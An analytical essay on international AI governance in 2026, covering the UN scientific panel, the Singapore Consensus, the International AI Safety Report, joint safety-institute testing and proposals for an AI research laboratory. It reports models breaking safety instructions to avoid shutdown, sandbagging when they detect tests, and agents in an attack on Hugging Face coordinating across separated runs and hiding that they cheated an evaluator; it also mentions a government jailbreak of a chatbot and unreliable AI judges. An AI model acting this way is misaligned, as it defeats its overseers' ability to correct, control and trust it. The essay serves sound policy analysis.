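Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said the panel deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Members do not have to endorse every point. The consensus requirement prevents one member's personal concerns from shaping the report, but it also favours older, better-studied results over new and alarming ones.

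### What the July report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It reports that models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. Testers may miss such behaviour because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. Several developers now restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they choose the thresholds themselves, and there is no standard system for others to verify compliance.

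The same model's safeguards protect people in some countries less than in others. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The panel also says that safeguards designed for other markets may miss, for example, a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

The panel describes a dilemma in which governments need good evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act. For example, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% in the United States, while Danish data show almost no effect. A Danish minister who waits for the disagreement to be resolved may leave a cohort of school leavers without help, but acting at once may mean spending money on a problem that Denmark's labour market has already prevented.

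The dilemma is worse for rules on AI because little is known about which of them work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including codes of ethics, technical standards and binding laws, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. It can therefore be much more confident in telling governments that safeguards are weak than in telling them which policy would strengthen those safeguards.

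The panel's figures on concentration support the earlier account of company power. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Single suppliers dominate several earlier steps in the supply chain. For example, ASML dominates the most advanced machines for printing chips, and NVIDIA dominates the design of AI chips. The panel concludes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

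The model counts are a rough guide because they weight modest but notable models the same as frontier ones. They probably overstate how many organisations can train the most capable systems.

### What outsiders can know

The panel acknowledges that this concentration affects its own subject. Companies largely design the safety evaluations for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without standard independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel itself is in a weaker position than many government testers because it reviews existing research and cannot make a company hand over anything else.

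The panel's discussion of automated AI research shows the difficulty of assessing frontier AI without access to the companies. Its report relies on two public benchmarks and on reports that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. On one of the benchmarks, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that these results are a minimum because models have improved since. METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving because it had access to the company, which the panel's 40 experts lacked.

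The panel can cite METR's work in its next report, which is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. An annual review is very fast by the standards of climate science, but slow compared with the pace of the companies the panel studies. If Anthropic keeps finishing a model every month or two, it may have trained several more by May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI moved faster with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which concerns the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on 20 July, and the panel published the brief on 21 September. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so the panel still had to wait for others to release the facts.

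According to the brief, the agents also communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Bengio said three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The panel offers two explanations for the incident. The more obvious is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better isolation would largely fix the first problem, but the second might require different training methods. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have to vary the training process and see whether the behaviour came back, which OpenAI can do but the panel cannot.

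The brief does not estimate how likely or how soon a severe loss of control is. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), goes further and says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". One company's failure, even alongside the laboratory research, is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the panel issued an unedited version of the brief. I would put more weight on the brief's account of the incident than on the press release's claim.

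The panel might come to know more than any developer about patterns across AI incidents. It points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If several companies each reported one strange failure, a central reviewer could notice that the failures had a common cause, much as accident investigators do in aviation. This would depend on the companies reporting their failures. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel's work, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but he cannot require them to.

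### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out, and more than 30 of the panel's members were due to attend. The UN had sent the report to all 193 member states, but small delegations had little time to digest a technical document of more than 40 pages, plus references. The UN's website offers the executive summary in the six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

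The Dialogue's contribution was mostly procedural. It gave governments a common text to discuss and the panel an audience that includes states without AI institutes. The panel undertook to take the outcomes into account and said it was ready for new tasks from member states, so governments now have a way to influence which topics it studies without editing its findings. The meeting placed no obligations on developers, and the General Assembly had given it no power to do so.

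In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. It called on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Those countries evidently did not think the Dialogue had filled that role. Just before the Dialogue met in Geneva, the panel had written that existing meetings between developers, states and scientists were partial and ad hoc, and that the world needed more sustained processes. A two-day annual meeting does not obviously meet that need, though it would be unfair to judge the Dialogue on a single session.

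### Independence from companies, governments and the UN

During the negotiations, states widely agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Oweke explains that industry funds much AI research, which skews it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that reviews existing research inherits part of this skew, even if its members are independent. For example, if nobody has funded a study of chatbots in rural clinics, the panel can only note that none exists.

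Four of the panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at large US technology firms, which raises a more direct concern. The panel's report lists only two members under the United States, so at least two of the four must appear under other countries. Sorting the experts by nationality therefore hides some of the influence that American companies might have.

Excluding these people altogether would probably be a mistake, because they understand how companies build and test models. They may also know of unpublished results, although they presumably cannot share them. Four of the 40 members could not win a vote, but the panel works by broad consensus, which gives a few determined objectors more influence than they would have in a majority vote. A sensible safeguard would be for members to stand aside when the panel assesses their employer's models, and for the panel to publish a record of when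 they did.

Governments are less of a worry on paper, since panel members serve in a personal capacity. The UN itself is a subtler problem because its agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money. Oweke writes that states did not want to leave the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped instead to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. Yet according to the panel's September press release, this office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The office, ITU and UNESCO also reviewed the candidates.

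According to the press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve findings. I know of no evidence to the contrary. But the secretariat may provide "substantive support" when the panel asks, and whoever prepares background papers for busy experts can affect what those experts notice. The negotiators did not settle how the panel would make its rules, which is a bigger weakness here than any individual appointment.

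### Whether developing countries have a voice

Developing countries had asked for a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any such government role in administration because they feared political influence. Governments with that role may be tempted to guide the panel's conclusions too, but without it the panel may overlook what poorer countries need to know.

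The panel's membership is much broader than that of a typical gathering of AI companies. It includes nationals of 37 countries, with eight members from African states and two each from the United States, China and Germany. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been called on the appointment. The bloc presumably considered the panel worth having even though some of its demands had not been met.

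Supporters of the UN process often say that more than 100 countries lack a meaningful voice in AI governance. The panel repeats a 2025 figure from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions on the subject. That is about 61% of the UN's membership. The figure predates the first Dialogue and measures participation rather than influence, which is harder to count.

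All 118 of the states missing from the main discussions, a majority of the world's states, could attend the next Dialogue. Measured by attendance, the problem would then be solved, even if no developer changed anything in response. Attendance is a first step, but to have a meaningful voice a country would also need people who can assess a model, and perhaps some means of refusing one that fails. The panel makes a similar point about capacity, noting that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy and that even most advanced economies lack the necessary technical staff.

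### McNeil's objection

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that broader participation may make concentration worse. The panel wants more countries to benefit from AI, which requires data centres, chips and expertise, and it looks partly to private investors to supply them. The companies best able to do so already dominate the industry. A country might build a data centre through a domestic firm but still run OpenAI's models on NVIDIA's chips through Microsoft's cloud, which would give it more AI but very little more control over it.

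McNeil argues that UN documents since 2019 have treated the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and focused on how more countries can join in. The High-Level Advisory Body warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies, but little of that warning remained in the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted. McNeil acknowledges that the panel's report confronts this concentration more directly than earlier UN documents did, but argues that it still treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommends no reform that would redistribute control.

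Part of this criticism is unfair. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe reforms. Guterres, not the panel, proposed the global fund that McNeil calls the panel's proposed response, and the panel mentions it in one sentence as something that may help. But the panel's examples do lean towards attracting investment. Just as it mentioned the fund, it could also set out what competition law or publicly owned computing might achieve, without recommending either.

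The argument also has a gap, because countries can adopt AI in ways that leave them less dependent. The panel points out that when users download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its producer cannot revoke access and sensitive data can stay in the country. However, open-weight models do not reduce dependence on chip suppliers, and they make misuse harder to prevent. Countries that refuse to adopt AI also give up benefits. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and a health ministry might reasonably accept some dependence on a foreign supplier for that.

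McNeil's case is most persuasive on the proposed fund. Countries would gain some bargaining power if the fund gave them money to spend on whichever system suited them. But if the big companies contributed credits for their own cloud services, as companies often prefer to do, the fund would bring those companies customers. The terms on which companies may contribute will therefore matter more than the total raised.

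### A rival venue in Shanghai

Developing countries can now also pursue these aims outside the UN. Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, the founding members of WAICO, the China-sponsored AI cooperation organisation, signed its agreement in Shanghai. WAICO is still some way from operating. How many signatories ratify the agreement, and who pays for the organisation, will show how serious they are.

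WAICO competes with the Dialogue more than with the panel. Both WAICO and the Dialogue offer governments a place to discuss cooperation on AI, but WAICO's stated aims include no clear equivalent to the panel's annual review of the science. The UN has a large advantage in membership, since WAICO's 29 founders equal only 15% of the UN's total. But because WAICO is smaller and has a powerful sponsor, its members may find it easier to agree on practical help, such as training or access to computing. That could appeal to countries that got little from Geneva beyond a report. McNeil's worry about dependence on American suppliers would then apply to Chinese suppliers.

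So far governments have not had to choose between WAICO and the UN panel. Brazil and Russia have joined WAICO and, like China, have nationals on the panel. The American objection to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence applies more obviously to an organisation that China sponsors than to a panel with two Chinese members out of 40. But by voting against the panel, the United States made it harder to present the UN as the alternative to WAICO.

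## The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel can point out unanswered questions about AI, but nobody has to work on them. Two slightly older projects, led by some of the same scientists, go into more detail about safety research. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research problems that more than 100 academics, officials and company staff drew up in 2025 and revised in 2026. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments nominate advisers to the Report and send officials to the Singapore meetings, but neither project is an intergovernmental body or has a research budget. They can influence what companies study only by persuading the companies or guiding funders.

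### How researchers wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore held the first meeting on 26 April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight academics, based in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore, drafted the text by combining the first International AI Safety Report with existing lists of research priorities. The paper names 13 of these lists, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Everyone attending could comment on the draft over several rounds, in writing and in person. The final version keeps the points on which participants broadly agreed.

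This was a quick way to produce a common text, but it gave an early advantage to problems that developers had already chosen to work on. Company staff also commented on the draft. The contributors include four people from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. They all contributed as individuals, so none committed an employer to anything. No major Chinese developer is listed, although researchers from Tsinghua University and several Chinese research institutes are.

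The participants considered only technical research on making AI trustworthy, not research on policy. They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they learn. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. For example, an AI company that finds that a new system could help criminals may want to warn its rivals so that they can guard against the same misuse. It would have more reason to keep quiet about a technique for drawing even more dangerous abilities out of a model.

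### Three groups of problems

The first group concerns assessing risk. One question is how much a model increases what a malicious person can do. Researchers can study this with an uplift study, which compares how well people with and without access to the model do at a task, such as planning a cyberattack. If both do equally badly, the model probably adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming. Song and colleagues also want a secure way for outsiders to test models without letting the tester copy the model or the developer see the tests. A developer that knew the tests in advance could train its model to pass them.

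The second group concerns building trustworthy systems, from defining how a system should behave to checking that it does. One problem is making safeguards survive when users modify open-weight models. Users can currently often remove these safeguards with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful examples. The 2025 list suggests changing what a model learns in the first place, for instance by teaching it harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

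The third group covers controlling systems after deployment, including whether a weaker AI system that people trust can reliably supervise a stronger one that they don't. Researchers have tried giving the supervisor more computing power, or having two strong systems debate so that the weaker one can judge between them. Another idea is to build a chain in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one, and to estimate how often the whole chain works. If a chain needed all three of its links to work, and each worked 90% of the time independently of the others, the chain would work about 73% of the time. So a method that looks good at each step may still be far too unreliable for a very capable system.

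These are difficult research questions, but the 2025 text does not rank them or attach funding or deadlines. A developer could work on uplift studies, ignore secure outside testing and still truthfully say it was pursuing the Singapore priorities.

### The 2026 revision

Researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore again on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the result. Chinese companies took part this time, with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei joining those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Meserole moved up to the 14-member steering committee, which gave the developers' association a role in directing the work.

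The new edition adds a fourth group, societal resilience, which means preparing society for misuse and failures that developers do not prevent. The topic was a short part of the section on control in 2025, and it became its own group because incidents were increasing, especially cyberattacks and fake sexual images. It includes research on patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies would do much of this work, so the change makes the list more useful to governments but somewhat less about what AI companies should do.

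The 2026 edition also sorts the research into seven areas of policy and identifies the most urgent directions in each. On child safety, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards and durable safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. If they are right, a norm or a law might have stopped those incidents, but a better research agenda would not have.

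One new priority concerns the automation of AI research inside companies. The 2026 list includes ways to measure that automation, and secure infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. It also includes research on how people can check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, since developers increasingly rely on this kind of supervision for safety work. These proposals go well beyond sharing information that companies can easily give up, because they would expose activities that companies treat as commercially sensitive.

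A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The report draws openly and heavily on practices that leading developers described to its authors. This is a sensible way to spread good practice to less experienced firms, but we learn little from it about whether the leading firms took direction from Singapore.

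### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a more official origin, a mandate from leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit for an evidence base to inform decisions about general-purpose AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and has ultimate responsibility for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the team of more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed in some way.

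An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations gave technical feedback. The published list of nominating bodies includes 29 countries, among them China, India and Britain, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the United States. As with the UN panel, governments do not approve the findings, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The British government was more closely involved than the others because AISI staff ran the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

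Eighteen companies also reviewed a draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Consulting the companies makes technical mistakes less likely, and letting independent writers decide which comments to adopt gives some protection against self-interested ones. Publishing the comments and the writers' replies would let readers judge how well that protection worked.

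The Report makes no policy recommendations. Each of its sections identifies gaps in the evidence that could guide future research, without assigning the work to anyone. For example, in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. But Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still stop people who have the information. To find out, somebody would have to fund a carefully supervised laboratory study with safe substitutes, recruit novices and get access to a capable model, but no institution is required to do this.

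This restraint probably helps the Report keep the support of governments that disagree about regulation. China and Britain can both nominate advisers to a review that does not set their funding priorities. The drawback is that the organisations best placed to close some gaps have reasons not to. The Report notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. An academic who wants to know how often criminals use a particular chatbot for fraud needs data the company may not want to release.

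The Report sets priorities more directly through its scope. The first edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the second concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The second edition describes this focus as complementing broader assessments such as the UN panel's. A funder who uses the Report to look for neglected questions will now find many about cyberattacks and loss of control, and fewer about discrimination.

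### The same people in several rooms

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and served on both Singapore committees. Sören Mindermann helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus and advised Bengio on the Report. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was a senior adviser to the Report and served on both Singapore committees. The Singapore participants deliberately built on the Report, so the two projects' conclusions would have overlapped a good deal even if few other scientists shared them.

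Some of this overlap extends to China. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped to plan the Singapore meetings and contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an expert report that the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published in November. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed. The report calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable. It assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

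The overlap in contributors keeps the documents' terms compatible, so an official who has read one can follow the next. But it also makes the four documents much weaker evidence of agreement across the field than four written independently would be. Researchers who think loss of control is a distraction, or who would put more money into studying discrimination, may be missing from all of them.

### What the safety institutes have tested together

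National institutes have begun working together on a few of these questions. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the British science ministry (DSIT). The new name omits the word "safety", and the announcement emphasised measurement and public trust.

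The network had published three joint tests by July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the third concerned agents and that members released the results when they met in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the test's two parts in detail.

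| | Leaks of sensitive information, and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Britain |
| Models | Two acting as agents, two judging them | Two acting as agents |
| Material | About 1,500 tasks, in nine languages | Two public sets of hacking tasks |
| Main question | Do agents act safely, and can an AI judge tell? | Which test settings change the result? |

In the first part, agents passed about 40% of the safety tasks in English. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%. In an earlier joint exercise that tested conversation instead of actions, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The institutes warn that the two exercises used different models and topics, and that the newer dataset was small. Still, the large gap suggests that a model can be much less safe when carrying out tasks than in conversation.

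One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. This matters for the Singapore Consensus's question about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A developer that relied on judges like these to review its agents would miss some unsafe behaviour and think its agents safer than they were.

In the cybersecurity tests, agents ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, depending on the model. A more capable agent could have worked around the faults, but the scores may have understated what these two models could do. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process produced almost no extra successes, so the original limit was high enough for these models.

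The institutes focused on how to test and did not name the models. That makes sense for scientists trying to agree on methods, but it also meant that no developer had to explain a poor result in public. UK AISI lists participants from every network member except the United States.

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent evaluators can choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. In a separate paper, the French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. This could help a small institute avoid spending a year on a test that nobody will use. So far the network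 has mainly influenced evaluators, and it will influence developers only if they adopt the same methods or a regulator requires them to.

Individual institutes can affect companies more directly. Britain's institute broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The head of its testing team says that it shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the public. These tests change some of the companies' work on safeguards, one flaw at a time, but the institute could test Mythos only because Anthropic let it.

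### What the grants amount to

The best-known public programme for outside research is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in 2025. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Its supporters include the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, philanthropists, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

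Split equally among 60 research projects, the international fund would give each about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using coding agents at a rate that would cost about the same per year at list prices. The comparison is rough, partly because the grants can come with free computing.

Other public funding is similarly modest. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, is giving four of the projects $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second. The Indian Express puts total government backing for Britain's institute at £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive only about $10 million this year. The institutes spend most of that money on their own staff and testing, not on grants to outside researchers.

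It is also uncertain how long the grants will last. In February the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026. The project's website now says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Doctoral students who choose a subject because of such a programme need more than one round of funding.

OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects win funding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is plausible because AISI selects the projects through a process that existed before OpenAI joined. The contribution is more likely to divide research between developers and outsiders than to let OpenAI steer independent work. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs large models and a lot of computing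 power, and that outsiders can explore ideas that fit no company's plans. The funded projects accordingly include work in game theory, economics and cryptography. Such work could be very important if current safety methods fail, but it does not change the developers' own agendas.

### Following the list or appearing on it

It would be easy to find companies doing research that the Singapore Consensus recommends, but some may be doing it for their own reasons. Thinking Machines Lab began offering grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits in August 2026, a month after the revised Consensus came out. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites proposals for making models better at cyber defence without making them equally good at attack, which is very similar to a priority in the Consensus. However, the company had just released two open-weight models, which gave it a strong reason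 of its own to fund this research, and it would probably have done so without the Consensus.

Uplift studies present the same problem, except that the company's work came before the Consensus. The 2025 Consensus recommends these studies and cites a test that OpenAI had already carried out on planning biological attacks. If OpenAI runs another next year, it may be continuing its own programme rather than following the recommendation. The Alignment Project does not show whether the Consensus influenced public funders either. AISI launched the project soon after the first Consensus, and two contributors to the Consensus, Bengio and Zico Kolter, sit on the project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. But the Consensus drew partly on AISI's own priorities, so influence could have run in either direction.

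Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research on "model organisms". Researchers deliberately give these models a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to check whether safety methods detect it. Such a survey can reveal a mismatch between what experts want and what researchers do, but this one came out before the Consensus, so it cannot show that the Consensus corrected the mismatch. Neither the survey nor the record of grants and joint tests shows whether companies follow the list or the list records what they already do.

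A better study would count companies' safety papers by topic for several years before and after April 2025, and compare topics on the list with similar topics that the participants left out. Suppose papers on model organisms doubled after the Consensus. That would be little evidence that the Consensus caused the increase if papers on unlisted topics doubled too, since companies may just have hired more safety researchers. However, the Consensus covers so much of the field that few topics remain for comparison. A count of papers would also miss research that companies don't publish.

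The clearest sign of influence would be a company taking up a priority that requires it to give something up. Outside measurement of automated AI research is a good candidate, but other pressures explain METR's assessment of Anthropic at least as well as the Singapore list does. The assessment appeared only a few months after the 2026 list asked for such measures, but METR had been criticising Anthropic's evidence on the subject since May, before the list came out, and by September the company had promised outside evaluators much closer access. Those pressures came from inside the industry and from people who could examine Anthropic's claims in detail. To credit Singapore, we would want a memo or an interview in which someone at the company said the list had changed a decision about staff or compute.

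## Proposals for an international AI research laboratory

Even with grants and joint tests, companies still do most frontier research. Some researchers have therefore proposed an international laboratory with its own staff and computing power, which could study a question without first persuading a company that it matters. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva in 1954.

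Proposals for an international AI research laboratory differ on whether it would train frontier models itself or only study models that companies had already trained. Training its own models would make the laboratory far more expensive and more likely to speed up the race between developers.

### Four institutions proposed in 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments could create from scratch or build out of existing ones. Its 11 authors included three people from Google DeepMind, one from OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio.

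| Institution | What it would do | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The climate and biodiversity panels | Political pressure, and little research to assess |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow standard-setting, and states that stay out |
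| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give its members access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology, and users who cannot benefit from access alone |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, and the fusion experiment ITER | Access to models, and drawing experts away from developers |

Only the Collaborative and the Safety Project would have technical research or development as a main task. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now do much of the Commission's job. The Governance Organization would write rules and monitor compliance. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for a similar international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

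The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. It might build models itself or pay a developer to adapt one to a neglected language, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. It could also be useful politically, though Ho and colleagues call this more speculative. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter regulation, and a neutral coalition with capable AI of its own might reduce the fear of falling behind in the race.

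Ho and colleagues concede that many societies lack the education and infrastructure to use advanced AI, so the same money might do more good in another development programme. They also see a conflict between sharing powerful general-purpose models widely and keeping them from people who would misuse them. One of their answers is to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Applied strictly, that rule could exclude both the United States and China.

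The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and, through agreements with developers, access to advanced models. Everyone benefits from safety research whether or not they paid for it, so each developer has a reason to spend too little. An international project could share the cost, and its prestige might attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety.

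Ho and colleagues have two main doubts about an international AI safety project. It could pull safety researchers away from AI companies, leaving developers with fewer people who understand both a model and its dangers. They suggest joint appointments as a remedy. The project could also struggle to get close access to models, because researchers with that access may be able to copy them. Ho and colleagues leave open whether such a project would be the best way to make progress. They expected governments worried about the risks, such as those of the United States and Britain, to lead it. That looks less likely now that the United States has voted against the UN's scientific panel.

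### Whether CERN is a good model

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that governments are regulating AI before they understand its risks. He wants research to come first and guide regulation, and governments to then fund more research on whatever remains unresolved. His example is car safety. American insurers and officials used accident reports to design crash tests, and the results led to stricter standards and better reporting. Those tests arrived decades after the Model T, and Frazier wants an equivalent for AI sooner. Meta helped fund the series in which his paper appeared but had no editorial role.

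Frazier argues that research on risk needs stable funding, expertise and independence, and that a national laboratory would fall short on all three. Backers of a proposed American research cloud, for example, would have had to keep persuading Congress that it served the country's competitiveness.

Frazier admires CERN for several reasons. Each member state has one vote, scientists largely control the research, and the founding convention rules out military work. Several members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN. But Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI. CERN's founders were about a dozen European countries with similar values and a clear idea of what they wanted to study. An AI laboratory would need more members with less in common, and many of them regard AI as a source of national power.

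He therefore considers a body like the climate panel more realistic, although he warns against copying the way it is funded. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, the panel lost nearly half its annual operating budget.

Governments have since set up the UN panel, which is close to this fallback, but it cannot pay for research to fill the gaps it finds. Frazier wanted public money for risk research because companies have little commercial reason to fund it. That reasoning supports building a laboratory, even if he is right that governments would be reluctant to build one.

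### An allied project to train frontier models

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also doubts that rivals could share a laboratory, and proposes that allies build one without them. It would be one of four linked institutions:

- National rules would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.
- An international agency would check those national rules, as the IAEA checks nuclear programmes.
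- An agreement among chip-producing states would deny advanced chips to countries outside the system.
- A partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs.

Belfield compares the partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies shared the cost of developing the F-35 aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

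The partners would first order chips from a generation not yet on sale. They would build a computing cluster in the United States, train one model and, if that went well, repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two. Chip makers would eventually sell their newest products to the partnership first, or only to it. Private developers could then join the partnership or work with smaller models. The US government would make the final decisions, and allies could object or leave.

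Belfield compares an allied project with leaving frontier development to companies or to a single government. Belfield ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility.

Some of these rankings look too high. Belfield expects a clear lead over China to give the partnership time for careful testing, but Amodei puts the American lead at only six to 12 months. The partnership's claim to legitimacy rests on several democracies taking part, and it is weaker if one of them makes the decisions. The allies would have some bargaining power because the Netherlands and Taiwan host essential parts of the chip supply chain. However, Belfield doubts that America's East Asian allies could risk using that power while they depend on American protection.

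### What a laboratory would cost

CERN's annual budget is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion Swiss francs (about $1.6 billion). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend CERN's annual budget in less than a day. Much of their money pays for data centres that serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending. But a laboratory training frontier models would still have to compete with these companies for chips.

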